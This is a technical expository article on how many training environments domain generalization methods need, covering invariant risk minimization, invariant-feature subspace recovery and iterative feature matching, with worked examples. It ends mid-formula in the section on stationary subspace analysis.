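# Domain generalization guarantees from few training environments: their assumptions and the evidence for them

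## Training environments, spurious features and the usual count

Domain generalization is the problem of learning from data gathered in several settings to perform well in settings that supplied no data. Researchers call each setting, such as a hospital, a country or a year, an environment or a domain, and each has its own data distribution. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, give the example of a diagnostic system trained on data from a few hospitals and then used in many others. In domain adaptation, by contrast, the learner has at least some unlabelled examples from the setting where it will be used.

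Much of the theory concerns how many training environments a method needs. For linear models, the usual answer is one more than the number of dimensions in which misleading features vary. That number may be very large for images or text.

### Invariant and spurious features

The standard illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show sand. A neural network trained on them can reach a low error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, which means its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The landscape is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data, but that relation changes from place to place. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang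 and colleagues, 2020) cites a real example, a finding that models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on signs of where the image came from rather than on disease in the lungs.

Shape and landscape both predict the label in a single set of photographs, and nothing in that set shows which feature to trust. Differences between environments can show this. Suppose cows stand on pasture in 80 percent of the cow pictures from one country and in 90 percent of those from another. The link between cows and green backgrounds is strong in both countries but varies, while the link between cows and cow shapes stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling all examples together destroys this information.

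Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train a predictor, minimizes the average loss over all environments pooled. It has no reason to avoid the background, which is right most of the time. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a constraint. It seeks a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w on top of it such that the same w is the best possible classifier in every training environment, and among all such pairs it takes the one with the lowest total loss:

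minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), subject to: w minimizes R^e(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, in every training environment e,

where R^e is the average loss in environment e. To see how the constraint bears on the cows, assume that the two animals are equally common and that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. A green background then means "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No single classifier of backgrounds is optimal in both, so a representation that consists of the background violates the constraint. For the usual losses, the constraint amounts to a demand that the expected label, given the representation, be the same in every training environment.

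Each constraint contains its own optimization problem, which makes the full problem hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a relaxed version, IRMv1, which fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty to the pooled loss. For each environment, the penalty is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to w, which is zero when w = 1 is optimal for that environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text classification, with training environments built to differ in the strength of the spurious correlation because the method depends on that variation.

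### The linear Gaussian model

How much variation is enough depends on how the data arise. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a model that several later proofs start from. In each environment e, nature first draws a label y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, it draws two groups of hidden features from Gaussian distributions:

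z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I), the invariant features, in d_c dimensions;

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I), the spurious features, in d_s dimensions.

The learner observes only x = Rz, where z stacks z_c on top of z_e and R is a fixed, unknown matrix that loses no information. This map from hidden features to inputs is called the mixing. Each coordinate of x may combine animal and landscape features, as the pixels of a photograph do.

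η, μ_c, σ_c and R are the same in every environment. The class mean μ_e and the variance σ_e² may take any value in a new environment, so a background that appeared with cows in training may appear with camels later. The two class means have opposite signs only for convenience, and the proofs do not require it. The assumption of linear mixing matters much more, since Rosenfeld and colleagues show that under nonlinear mixing IRM can fail unless the training environments nearly cover the space of possible environments.

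The goal is the optimal invariant predictor, which recovers z_c and applies the best classifier to it. In this model the log-odds of the label are linear in z_c, with coefficients 2μ_c/σ_c² and constant log(η/(1−η)). The invariant predictor has the same error in every environment, and no other predictor has a lower worst-case error when μ_e can take any value. In the training environments, however, a predictor that also uses the background is more accurate, so a method that finds the invariant predictor has to give up some training accuracy.

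Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM does not do this when the number of training environments, E, is d_s or less. If the spurious class means are linearly independent, some linear representation depends on spurious features, satisfies IRM's constraint in every training environment, and has a strictly lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor. Even a perfect solver would therefore return a predictor that relies on spurious features. IRM needs at least d_s + 1 environments, and *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) and other papers use this number as the baseline for new methods.

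A count of equations and unknowns explains the number. Take any weighted sum of the spurious features, with weights p. Its class mean in environment e is p·μ_e, and its variance is |p|²σ_e². When a Gaussian feature has class means m and −m and variance v, and the classes are equally common, the log-odds of the label equal 2m/v times the feature. The best classifier thus depends only on the ratio of mean to variance, and IRM's constraint holds if that ratio is equal in all environments. After a rescaling of p, the requirement becomes

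p·μ_e = σ_e² for every training environment e.

This is one linear equation per environment, in d_s unknown weights. If the means are independent, a solution exists for up to d_s environments. Each added environment removes one degree of freedom, and with d_s + 1 environments a solution exists only by coincidence. If photographs had a hundred independent aspects of background, IRM would need pictures from at least 101 countries.

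Other assumptions lead to similar counts. For linear regression, the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the dimension of the input and r is the rank of the learned representation. With d = 3 and r = 1, this is five, more than the classification model needs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, give a sufficient condition that requires the differences between environments to span every spurious direction. E environments yield at most E − 1 independent differences, so this condition again needs d_s + 1 environments. They note that fewer can be enough when the spurious variation has fewer dimensions or more structure.

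Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the threshold in simulation, with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9 percent accuracy, while the spurious features allowed 99.8 percent as long as their correlation with the label held. The researchers reversed that correlation at test time. With up to six environments, IRM generally did about as badly as ERM under the reversal, though a few runs succeeded at six. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. Without careful tuning of the penalty and the learning rate, IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution.

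### Three environments worked through

The smallest interesting case has one invariant feature, c, and two spurious features, s1 and s2. Let c have class mean 1 and variance 1 in every environment, and let the two labels be equally common. In the photographs, s1 could measure how green the ground is and s2 how much fencing is in view. Cows tend to appear with green ground in environment A and with fences in B, and both associations are reversed in C. The table gives the class means for the label +1 (cow); for −1 they change sign.

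| Environment | Class mean of (s1, s2) | Variance of each | Class mean of s1 + 4·s2 | Variance of s1 + 4·s2 | Mean divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 17 | 2/17 |
| B | (0, 2) | 4 | 8 | 68 | 2/17 |
| C | (−1, −1) | 1 | −5 | 17 | −5/17 |

Suppose only A and B are available for training. Neither spurious feature satisfies IRM's constraint by itself, since s1 is informative only in A and s2 only in B. But the equations above, 2·p1 = 1 for A and 2·p2 = 4 for B, have the solution p = (1/2, 2), which gives the feature s1 + 4·s2 up to scale. Its mean and variance are both four times as large in B as in A, so the ratio of mean to variance is the same in both environments, and so is the best classifier. The whole conditional distribution of the label given this feature is also identical in A and B, so the feature meets the exact definition of invariance as well as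 the relaxed test of IRMv1.

IRM then selects a classifier that uses s1 + 4·s2. The best classifier on c alone is right 84 percent of the time in every environment. Adding s1 + 4·s2 raises accuracy to about 87 percent in A and 92 percent in B, and the combined classifier satisfies the constraint in both. In C the sign of the spurious feature flips, and the combined classifier's accuracy falls to about 64 percent. Used alone, s1 + 4·s2 would be right only 11 percent of the time there. ERM has the same weakness, since both s1 and s2 rise with the label in the pooled data from A and B.

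Training on environment C as well adds the equation −p1 − p2 = 1. The weights found from A and B make the left side −2.5 instead of 1, so no purely spurious feature passes in all three environments.

IRM needs at least d_s + 1 environments, but a general guarantee takes at least one more. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM succeeds with more than d_s environments under a condition on the variances, which rules out any affine function (a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates) that equals σ_e² at every mean μ_e. That condition cannot hold with exactly d_s + 1 environments, because such a function always exists for d_s + 1 means in general position (with no accidental dependence among them), just as some line passes through any two points. For A, B and C it is 7/4 − (3/8)·m1 + (9/8)·m2, where m1 and m2 are the class means of s1 and s2. A blend of invariant and spurious features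 can therefore satisfy the constraint in all three environments if the invariant feature is strong enough, with a class mean of at least about 2.2 standard deviations. At the value of 1 chosen above, no such blend exists, and IRM can use only c.

### Unlimited data in each environment

All these counts assume that the learner has infinitely many examples from every training environment, and so knows each distribution exactly. Theorists assume this to separate failures caused by too few environments from failures caused by too few examples. Chen and colleagues use the term "environment complexity" for the number of training environments a method needs to find the invariant predictor under this assumption.

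The assumption makes impossibility results stronger. No number of photographs from A and B would reveal that s1 + 4·s2 is spurious, because its ratio of mean to variance is the same in both. Zhou and colleagues prove an extreme case for a linear Gaussian regression model. If the relation between the spurious features and the label is identical in all training environments, no amount of data identifies the invariant features.

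The assumption limits the positive results. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that every correlation in a finite sample carries some noise, so probably no useful predictor is exactly invariant. They took three environments in which the linear form of IRM finds the right answer and changed each probability by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might. The only solution left was a predictor that always outputs zero. Ahuja and colleagues avoid this by letting the constraint hold up to a slack ε, but the sample size they need grows as 1/ε². They also show that ERM stays biased even with unlimited data when the spurious features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it.

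The number of examples needed also depends on how different the environments are. In the regression model of Zhou and colleagues, the critical sample size per environment is proportional to d_c·d_s/(E·γ²), where γ measures how far apart the spurious features are in different environments, provided that they differ in every direction. No estimator is reliable below that size, and halving γ quadruples the critical size. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) gives a more general rule, in which the number needed per environment falls in proportion to 1/E until it reaches a fixed minimum. The derivation is doubtful because one step requires a single classifier trained on pooled data to fit the environments at least as well, on average, as separate classifiers trained on each, and the pooled classifier fits worse whenever the environments disagree.

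### When two environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues called their own theorem pessimistic. They remarked that often in their experiments "two environments are sufficient to recover invariances", and they left open which problems have this property.

Their best-known experiment, Colored MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a model that identifies every digit correctly would score 75 percent. Each image is red or green, and the colour disagrees with the label in 20 percent of cases in one training environment, 10 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4 percent accuracy in training and 17.1 percent in the test. IRM reached 70.8 and 66.9 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a model given only grey images. Kamath and colleagues point out that the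 researchers chose IRM's settings partly by performance on the test environment, which biases the comparison in its favour. The experiment is also weak evidence against the linear count, because colour is a single spurious dimension and d_s + 1 is therefore two, the number of training environments used.

A simulation in the same paper provides stronger evidence. It had ten causal and ten spurious dimensions but only three training environments, whereas the d_s + 1 count would require eleven. IRM still estimated the true weights far more accurately than ERM, in most cases by orders of magnitude. However, the environments differed in a very orderly way, since a single number set the size of the noise in each.

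Kamath and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of order. They reduced Colored MNIST to two binary features, a digit bit that is wrong with a fixed probability and a colour bit whose error rate changes with the environment. In this model, any two distinct environments determine exactly which predictors are invariant over the whole family of environments. The same holds for almost any two environments if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and the probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameters, so their behaviour over a small range determines them everywhere. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may be too few, because the pattern can change outside the range they cover.

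Having enough training environments does not help if the method uses them badly. In one version of the two-bit problem, the digit bit is wrong 10 percent of the time. The colour bit is wrong 20 percent of the time in one training environment, 25 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test environment. The test loss is 0.18 for the exact form of IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the linear form, which IRMv1 approaches as its penalty grows. Adding any number of training environments with a colour error below 28 percent does not change the predictor that the linear form chooses.

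A small number of training environments can be provably enough, but only if the ways environments differ are restricted and the method exploits that restriction. Within the linear Gaussian model, Wang and colleagues prove that two environments are enough for a method that recovers the invariant features from class covariances. Chen and colleagues prove that a number of environments logarithmic in d_s is enough for iterative feature matching if the spurious covariances contain independent random variation. They show that, under the same assumption, ERM and IRM can still fail with d_s or fewer environments.

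## Recovering the invariant features from class means and covariances

IRM searches for a representation and a classifier together, which makes its optimization problem hard to solve. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) separates the two tasks. Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) first finds the combinations of inputs that contain no spurious features, then fits an ordinary classifier to them. To find these combinations, ISR-Mean uses only the average input of one class in each environment, and ISR-Cov uses only the covariance matrix of that class in each environment.

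Both algorithms assume the linear Gaussian model, in which the learner observes x = Rz. For simplicity, x has as many dimensions as z, so R is an invertible square matrix. Let R_c stand for the d_c columns of R that multiply the invariant features, and R_s for the d_s columns that multiply the spurious ones. Then

x = R_c z_c + R_s z_e.

The columns of R_s span the spurious subspace, which contains every change to an input that the spurious features alone can produce. For a photograph, these are the changes in the pixels when the background changes and the animal stays the same. A weighted sum of the inputs, with weights p, equals

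p·x = (R_cᵀp)·z_c + (R_sᵀp)·z_e.

The sum is free of spurious features exactly when R_sᵀp = 0, that is, when p is perpendicular to the spurious subspace. There are d_c independent weight vectors that satisfy this condition, and their sums determine z_c up to an invertible linear map, which makes no difference to a linear classifier. A learner that can locate the spurious subspace can therefore recover the invariant features without knowing R.

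### ISR-Mean

ISR-Mean locates the subspace from the way class averages move between environments. It has four steps:

1. In each training environment e, compute m_e, the average input among examples with the label +1.
2. Stack these averages in a matrix, one row per environment, and apply principal component analysis. This standard technique finds perpendicular directions and the variance of the points along each.
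3. Keep the d_c directions with the lowest variance, which is zero when the data are unlimited.
4. Project all the training data onto these directions and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

The proof is short. In the model, m_e = R_c μ_c + R_s μ_e. The first term is the same in every environment and cancels when one average is subtracted from another:

m_e − m_e′ = R_s(μ_e − μ_e′).

Every difference between class means thus lies in the spurious subspace. If d_s + 1 environments have spurious means in general position, so that none is an affine combination of the others, then subtracting one mean from the rest gives d_s linearly independent vectors. These stay independent after multiplication by R_s, because R is injective, so they span the spurious subspace. A direction along which the class means have zero variance is perpendicular to all these differences, and hence to the whole subspace.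 There are d_c linearly independent directions of this kind.

The last step then gives the optimal invariant predictor, because the projected inputs and the label have the same joint distribution in every environment. The best classifier on the pooled projected data is therefore also the best in each environment.

Wang and colleagues state the condition on the means slightly too strongly. They require the means of all E environments to be affinely independent, which is impossible in d_s dimensions when E exceeds d_s + 1. The proof needs only d_s + 1 of the means to be affinely independent, so additional environments cause no difficulty.

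With E ≤ d_s environments, the class means vary along only E − 1 spurious directions. More than d_c directions have zero variance, so a rule that keeps d_c of them has to choose arbitrarily. In their 2023 extension, Wang and colleagues recommend removing only the directions in which the class means vary. With unlimited data, this rule never discards an invariant feature, but it keeps d_s − (E − 1) spurious dimensions.

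### ISR-Cov

ISR-Cov looks at how widely the inputs of a class spread instead of where they are centred. Its steps are:

1. In each environment, compute Σ_e, the covariance matrix of the inputs with the label +1.
2. Choose two environments with different matrices and subtract one from the other.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of the difference and keep the d_c whose eigenvalues are closest to zero. With unlimited data these eigenvalues are exactly zero.
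4. Project the training data onto these directions and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

Within a class, the invariant features have variance σ_c² and the spurious features have variance σ_e², so

Σ_e = σ_c² R_c R_cᵀ + σ_e² R_s R_sᵀ.

The invariant term is again the same everywhere. Subtraction removes it:

Σ_1 − Σ_2 = (σ_1² − σ_2²) R_s R_sᵀ.

If the two variances differ, this matrix maps a vector p to zero exactly when R_sᵀp = 0, so its null space is the set of weights that ignore the spurious features. Two environments are enough for any d_s, and no method could work with only one.

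One difference between covariance matrices can replace d_s differences between class means because a covariance matrix describes all directions at once. A class mean moves along only one line between two environments, but a change in σ_e² alters the spread along every spurious direction, since the model gives all spurious features the same variance. The argument also holds for other spurious covariance matrices, provided that the difference between the two environments' matrices is invertible. If the variance of one independent spurious feature stayed the same while the others changed, that feature would remain in the null space of the difference, and ISR-Cov would keep it.

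Wang and colleagues note that a revised version of the feature-matching paper by Chen and colleagues contains a similar two-environment algorithm under stricter assumptions.

### Both algorithms on environments A, B and C

The three environments from the earlier example show what each algorithm can detect. Suppose the learner observes only three mixtures of the invariant feature c and the spurious features s1 and s2: x1 = c + s1, x2 = s1 + s2 and x3 = s2. No single input is invariant, but x1 − x2 + x3 equals c. The table gives class means for the label +1 (cow).

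| Environment | Mean of (c, s1, s2) | Variance of s1 and s2 | Mean of (x1, x2, x3) | Mean of x1 − x2 + x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | (3, 2, 0) | 1 |
| B | (1, 0, 2) | 4 | (1, 2, 2) | 1 |
| C | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | (0, −2, −1) | 1 |

Suppose first that ISR-Mean has data only from A and B. Their class means differ by (2, 0, −2), so the algorithm can rule out only one direction. It keeps the input x2, which has a class mean of 2 in both environments, although x2 is the purely spurious sum s1 + s2. The remaining features are c and s1 + s2, and ISR-Mean cannot identify which one is spurious. Fitting a linear classifier to both by least squares, with equal amounts of data from A and B, gives the score c + 0.4(s1 + s2). This classifier is right about 94 percent of the time in A and 88 percent in B. In C, where the class mean of s1 + s2 is −2, its accuracy is about 57 percent, compared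 with 84 percent for c alone.

Environment C provides the missing difference, because the averages of A and C differ by (3, 4, 1). The only weights perpendicular to both differences are multiples of (1, −1, 1), so ISR-Mean returns x1 − x2 + x3, which is c.

ISR-Cov finds the same direction from A and B alone. Subtracting the covariance matrix of B from that of A gives −3 times the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1), whose null space is spanned by (1, −1, 1). ISR-Cov excludes the input x2, which ISR-Mean wrongly selected, because its variance is 2 in A and 8 in B. However, ISR-Cov cannot identify the invariant direction from A and C, because their spurious variances are equal and their covariance matrices are therefore identical.

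IRM makes a different mistake on A and B by accepting s1 + 4·s2. ISR-Mean rejects that feature because its class mean rises from 2 to 8. Conversely, IRM rejects s1 + s2 because its ratio of mean to variance is 1 in A and 1/4 in B.

### Assumptions compared with those of IRM

The table sets out the conditions under which each method has a guarantee in the linear Gaussian model, with unlimited data.

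| | IRM | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | d_s + 1 at the least, d_s + 2 for the general guarantee | d_s + 1 | 2 |
| Spurious class means | In general position | In general position | No condition |
| Spurious variances | Not an affine function of the means | No condition | Different in at least two environments |
| Optimization | Non-convex | Eigenvectors, then a convex fit | Eigenvectors, then a convex fit |
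| Needs d_c as an input | No | Yes | Yes |

Within this model, ISR's conditions are strictly weaker than IRM's. IRM's condition on the variances, from Rosenfeld and colleagues, implies the condition for ISR-Cov, because if all the spurious variances were equal, a constant function, which is affine, would match them. ISR-Mean also works with exactly d_s + 1 environments, such as A, B and C, but IRM can still fail with that many if the invariant feature is strong.

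ISR-Cov can succeed even when the spurious class means are the same in every training environment. Suppose green ground were equally common behind cows in every training country, but varied more from picture to picture in some countries than in others. ISR-Mean would have no difference in means to use, but the difference in variance would be enough for ISR-Cov.

Outside the model, the comparison is less favourable to ISR. IRM requires the relation between a feature and the label to stay the same across environments, whereas ISR requires the feature's distribution within each class to stay the same. Suppose c has class mean 1 and variance 1 in one environment, and class mean 2 and variance 2 in another. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of the label are 2c in both environments, so c is invariant in the sense that matters for prediction, and IRM can keep it. ISR-Mean would discard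 c because its mean changes, and ISR-Cov would discard it because its variance changes. The strict requirement that lets ISR reject s1 + 4·s2 would therefore also make it reject a useful feature in this case.

Neither search for the spurious subspace requires the distributions to be Gaussian, since the derivations use only means and covariances. The Gaussian assumption matters in the last step, where it ensures that a linear classifier is optimal. The search also works when class proportions change, because it is done one class at a time, although such changes would affect the constant term of the final classifier.

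Neither algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution. Standard routines compute eigenvectors reliably, and logistic regression is convex, so any minimum it reaches is global. Each algorithm requires about as much computation as ERM plus one eigenvector calculation.

A result by Zhou and colleagues indicates that this ease of computation depends on the model. They construct data with a single predictive invariant direction, which an exhaustive search can find from a number of examples polynomial in the size of the problem. Any fast algorithm that found it from as many examples would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be intractable. The construction works with only two environments. Many of its directions are stable but don't help predict the label, and finding the one that does is the difficult part, whereas in the linear Gaussian model this step is an ordinary regression.

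### Using several classes

The binary version of ISR-Mean ignores the examples with the label −1. This loses no information under the model, because the spurious mean for −1 is the negative of the mean for +1. When the mean for cows moves by some vector, the mean for camels moves by the opposite vector, along the same line. *Invariant Feature Subspace Recovery for Multi-Class Classification*, an earlier account of the extension to several classes, attributes the use of a single class to the model's assumptions.

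In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues drop the mirror symmetry and let every class y have its own spurious mean μ_{y,e} in each environment. Their algorithm, ISR-Multiclass, applies principal component analysis separately to each class's E means. Each class yields up to E − 1 directions in which its mean moves, all in the same spurious subspace. The algorithm then stacks the directions from all k classes and uses a singular value decomposition to extract the d_s-dimensional subspace they span. It projects the data onto the directions perpendicular to this subspace and fits a classifier as before.

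With k classes there are k(E − 1) directions in total. They can span d_s dimensions only if k(E − 1) ≥ d_s, so the required number of environments becomes

E ≥ ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the photographs with a hundred aspects of background, ISR-Multiclass could manage with 11 countries instead of 101 if there were ten kinds of animal, and with two if there were a hundred kinds.

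A second class can replace a third environment. Suppose the spurious means for cows are still (2, 0) in environment A and (0, 2) in environment B, but those for camels are now (−2, 0) in A and (−2, −2) in B. The mean of s1 + s2 among cows is 2 in both environments, so the cow data alone still cannot show that s1 + s2 is spurious, but the camel data can because the mean there changes from −2 in A to −4 in B. Together, the two classes' means identify both spurious dimensions.

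For this to work, the classes' spurious means have to move in different directions between environments, which the condition stated by Wang and colleagues does not ensure. It requires the spurious means of all classes and environments, taken together, to span as many dimensions as their number allows, up to d_s. The algorithm, however, uses only the differences between environments within each class. Suppose the spurious means are (2, 0) for cows and (0, 2) for camels in one country, and (3, 1) and (1, 3) in another. These four vectors span both spurious dimensions, so the condition holds and, by the formula, two environments should be enough. But both classes have moved by (1, 1), and the algorithm can remove only that direction. The feature s1 − s2 has mean 2 for cows and −2 for camels in both countries, so it survives and looks like an excellent predictor, although the association may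 be reversed in a third country.

The proof shows that at least ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments are necessary, but to show that this many are sufficient, it has to assume that the differences between environments in the class means span the spurious subspace. This assumption holds with probability 1 if the spurious means are drawn independently for each class and environment from a continuous distribution. It fails when environments differ mainly in ways that affect all classes alike. For example, if one country has greener ground and more fences behind every animal, the means of a thousand classes provide no more information about the spurious subspace than the means of one.

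A feature may also be spurious for one class and essential for another. A separate projection for each class would handle this, but choosing among them requires knowing the class of a new example. ISR-Multiclass therefore uses one subspace for all classes and removes a feature from every class if it shifts in any of them.

### The regression version

In regression the label is a continuous number, so there are no classes whose averages the learner could compare. Wang and colleagues use a different model for this case. The invariant features come first, with the same Gaussian distribution in every environment, and they determine the label as y = w_c·z_c + b_c. The spurious features are also a function of the invariant ones, but a function that changes with the environment:

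z_e = W_e z_c + b_e.

The average of the spurious features in environment e is then μ_e = W_e μ_c + b_e. ISR-Regression averages all inputs in each environment, regardless of label, and otherwise proceeds like ISR-Mean. The proof is the same. The invariant features' contribution to the averages cancels, and d_s + 1 spurious means in general position determine the whole spurious subspace.

The assumption that the invariant features have a fixed distribution matters more in regression than in classification. For example, a model might predict an animal's weight from a photograph. If the animals in one country are larger on average, the mean of the size feature differs between countries, and ISR-Regression removes size as though it were spurious. This happens even if the relation between size and weight is identical in all countries, because the algorithm doesn't use that relation to choose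 the subspace.

With unlimited data, ERM also finds the invariant predictor in this model. The label depends exactly on z_c, so the invariant predictor has zero loss, and any predictor that minimizes the pooled loss must also have zero loss in every environment. If such a predictor gives weights v to the spurious features, v·μ_e must be the same in all environments. With d_s + 1 means in general position, this is only possible if v = 0. The ERM bias that Ahuja and colleagues found does not arise here, because the label neither affects the spurious features nor shares a hidden cause with them. The theorem shows that ISR-Regression works, but any advantage it has over ERM must come from limited data, regularization or incomplete optimization.

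### Finite samples and the choice of dimension

All four theorems assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the algorithms have to distinguish small eigenvalues caused by real shifts from those caused by sampling noise.

For ISR-Cov, the difficulty is greatest when the spurious variances are close. Suppose an invariant feature has variance 1 and each environment supplies n examples of the class. The chance difference between the two estimates of this variance has a standard deviation of about 2/√n, or 0.1 for n = 400. If the spurious variances in the two environments are 1 and 1.1, the real difference is also 0.1, so the algorithm can easily confuse the two kinds of feature. Halving the gap between the spurious variances quadruples the number of examples needed. In environments A and B, where the variances are 1 and 4, a hundred examples would usually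 be enough.

Wang and colleagues propose a more robust version that runs the subtraction on up to E(E − 1)/2 pairs of environments whose covariance matrices differ. Each pair gives one estimate of the d_c retained directions. The method averages these estimates by computing their flag mean, the set of directions that best aligns with all the estimated subspaces together. Errors that vary from pair to pair only partly cancel, because pairs that share an environment also share its sampling error.

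The remedy has two limits. The guarantee is most striking with only two environments, but they form a single pair, so there is nothing to average. With more environments, the analyst has to decide which pairs differ enough to include. For instance, the sample covariances of A and C would never be exactly equal, and including that pair would add only noise.

ISR-Mean has a similar weakness when the class means hardly move in some direction. Zhou and colleagues describe this with a matrix F, the sum of (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ over all pairs of environments. When the learner observes the features unmixed, F is E² times the covariance matrix of the spurious means that ISR-Mean analyses. The smallest eigenvalue of F measures how much these means differ across environments in the direction where they differ least. For A, B and C the eigenvalues are 12 and 16, so the means differ by about the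 same amount in both directions. Zhou and colleagues point out that the means can shift a lot in one coordinate and still barely change in other directions.

Finite samples are also why the learner needs to know d_c. With unlimited data, it could count the zero eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues did not know the number of spurious dimensions, d_s, in their real data sets, so they tuned it for ISR-Cov. For ISR-Mean they set it to 1, because each data set had two environments and two averages reveal only one direction. Tuning d_s well requires validation data in which the spurious correlation is weaker or absent, because removing fewer dimensions usually improves accuracy in the training environments, where the spurious features help.

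## Iterative feature matching and the logarithmic count

In the linear Gaussian model, all spurious features share one variance, and ISR-Cov needs only two environments in which that variance differs. Chen and colleagues let the spurious covariances take almost any form and analyse feature matching, which learns a projection of the inputs whose class-conditional distribution is the same in all training environments. Practitioners already used such methods on neural networks, but without a proof that the methods find invariant features.

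Their algorithm, iterative feature matching (IFM), processes the environments in small batches. According to their main theorem, the number of environments it needs grows with the logarithm of d_s. Chen and colleagues point out that common image benchmarks have only four to six environments, while the style differences between them probably have many dimensions. A method that needs d_s + 1 environments has no guarantee on such data.

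### The smoothed covariance assumption

The data model is otherwise close to the earlier one. The two labels are equally common, and the invariant features may have any fixed, invertible covariance matrix within a class. The spurious features, which are independent of them, have a covariance matrix Σ_e that depends on the environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues set Σ_e = σ_e² I. Chen and colleagues assume instead that

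Σ_e = M_e + G_e G_eᵀ.

M_e is an arbitrary covariance matrix, which an adversary may choose. Its squared spectral norm is at most D, so it contributes a variance of at most √D in any direction. G_e is a d_s × d_s matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries, drawn anew for each environment.

The name comes from smoothed analysis, a branch of computer science that studies how algorithms perform on worst-case inputs after a random disturbance. The disturbance here is large, since G_e G_eᵀ adds d_s to the expected variance in every spurious direction. M_e may still be far larger, because the theorem depends on D only through its logarithm.

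For the photographs, M_e could describe how greenery, fences and other aspects of the background usually vary in a country. The random part, drawn independently for each country, changes how much each aspect varies and which aspects vary together. The probability is then zero that two countries have exactly the same spurious covariance matrix, or that a fixed combination of background features has exactly the same variance in both. Chen and colleagues call their model a generalization of the earlier one, but it excludes the earlier one, because a random matrix of this kind is never exactly a multiple of the identity.

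### The algorithm

IFM takes the number of invariant dimensions, d_c, as an input and proceeds in rounds:

1. Pick a random batch of training environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest number k for which some projection onto k perpendicular directions has the same class-conditional second moments in every environment of the batch.
3. Project the data onto those k directions and discard the rest.
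4. Repeat until d_c dimensions remain, then fit a linear classifier by ERM.

In symbols, the second step looks for a matrix U with perpendicular rows of length 1, and a matrix C, such that

U · E_e[x xᵀ | y] · Uᵀ = C for every environment e in the batch.

The second-moment matrix E_e[x xᵀ | y] is the covariance matrix plus the outer product of the class mean with itself. In the proof and the examples below, the condition is on covariance matrices. Chen and colleagues match means and covariances separately in their experiments.

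A binary search can find k, because removing one direction from a matching projection leaves a smaller projection that also matches. The algorithm takes the largest matching projection to avoid discarding invariant features. If a matching projection lacked some combination of these features, the algorithm could add a direction perpendicular to the spurious subspace. The new feature would contain only invariant features, which are independent of the spurious ones within a class. Its variance and its covariances with the features already kept would therefore be the same in every environment, so the enlarged projection would still match. The largest matching projection thus contains every invariant direction, and each round removes only spurious dimensions.

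The theorem assumes that the algorithm solves the second step exactly. In practice, Chen and colleagues minimize the mismatch by stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike the eigenvector calculations of ISR, isn't guaranteed to reach a global optimum. *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions* (Király, von Bünau and colleagues, 2011) plots a case with three covariance matrices in two dimensions where a gradient search can stop at a direction that doesn't match.

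### What one round removes

The table shows three environments with the spurious features s1 (green ground) and s2 (fences). These environments have the same class means as the earlier environments A, B and C but new covariances. Within a class, s1 and s2 are uncorrelated, so the two variances describe the whole covariance matrix.

| Environment | Class mean of (s1, s2) | Variances of (s1, s2) | Class mean along (1, 1)/√2 | Variance along (1, 1)/√2 |
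|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | √2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | √2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (3, 1) | −√2 | 2 |

If the first batch consists of environments 1 and 2, the algorithm rejects s1 and s2 individually because the variance of each changes. The direction (1, 1)/√2, which is s1 + s2 up to scale, passes because it has variance 1.5 and the same class mean in both environments. The direction (1, −1)/√2 also has variance 1.5 in both, but the algorithm cannot keep the two directions together because their covariance is 0.5 in environment 1 and −0.5 in environment 2. It therefore removes only one of the two spurious dimensions. If the batch also contains environment 3, the algorithm removes both, because no spurious direction has the same variance in all three environments.

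A general rule comes from stationary subspace analysis, a technique for finding combinations of signals, such as brain recordings, whose statistics stay constant over time. Sundararajan, Pipiras and Pourahmadi (2019), in *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes*, proved that if Δ is a symmetric matrix with n₀ zero, n₊ positive and n₋ negative eigenvalues, the largest projection U with UΔUᵀ = 0 has

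n₀ + min(n₊, n₋)

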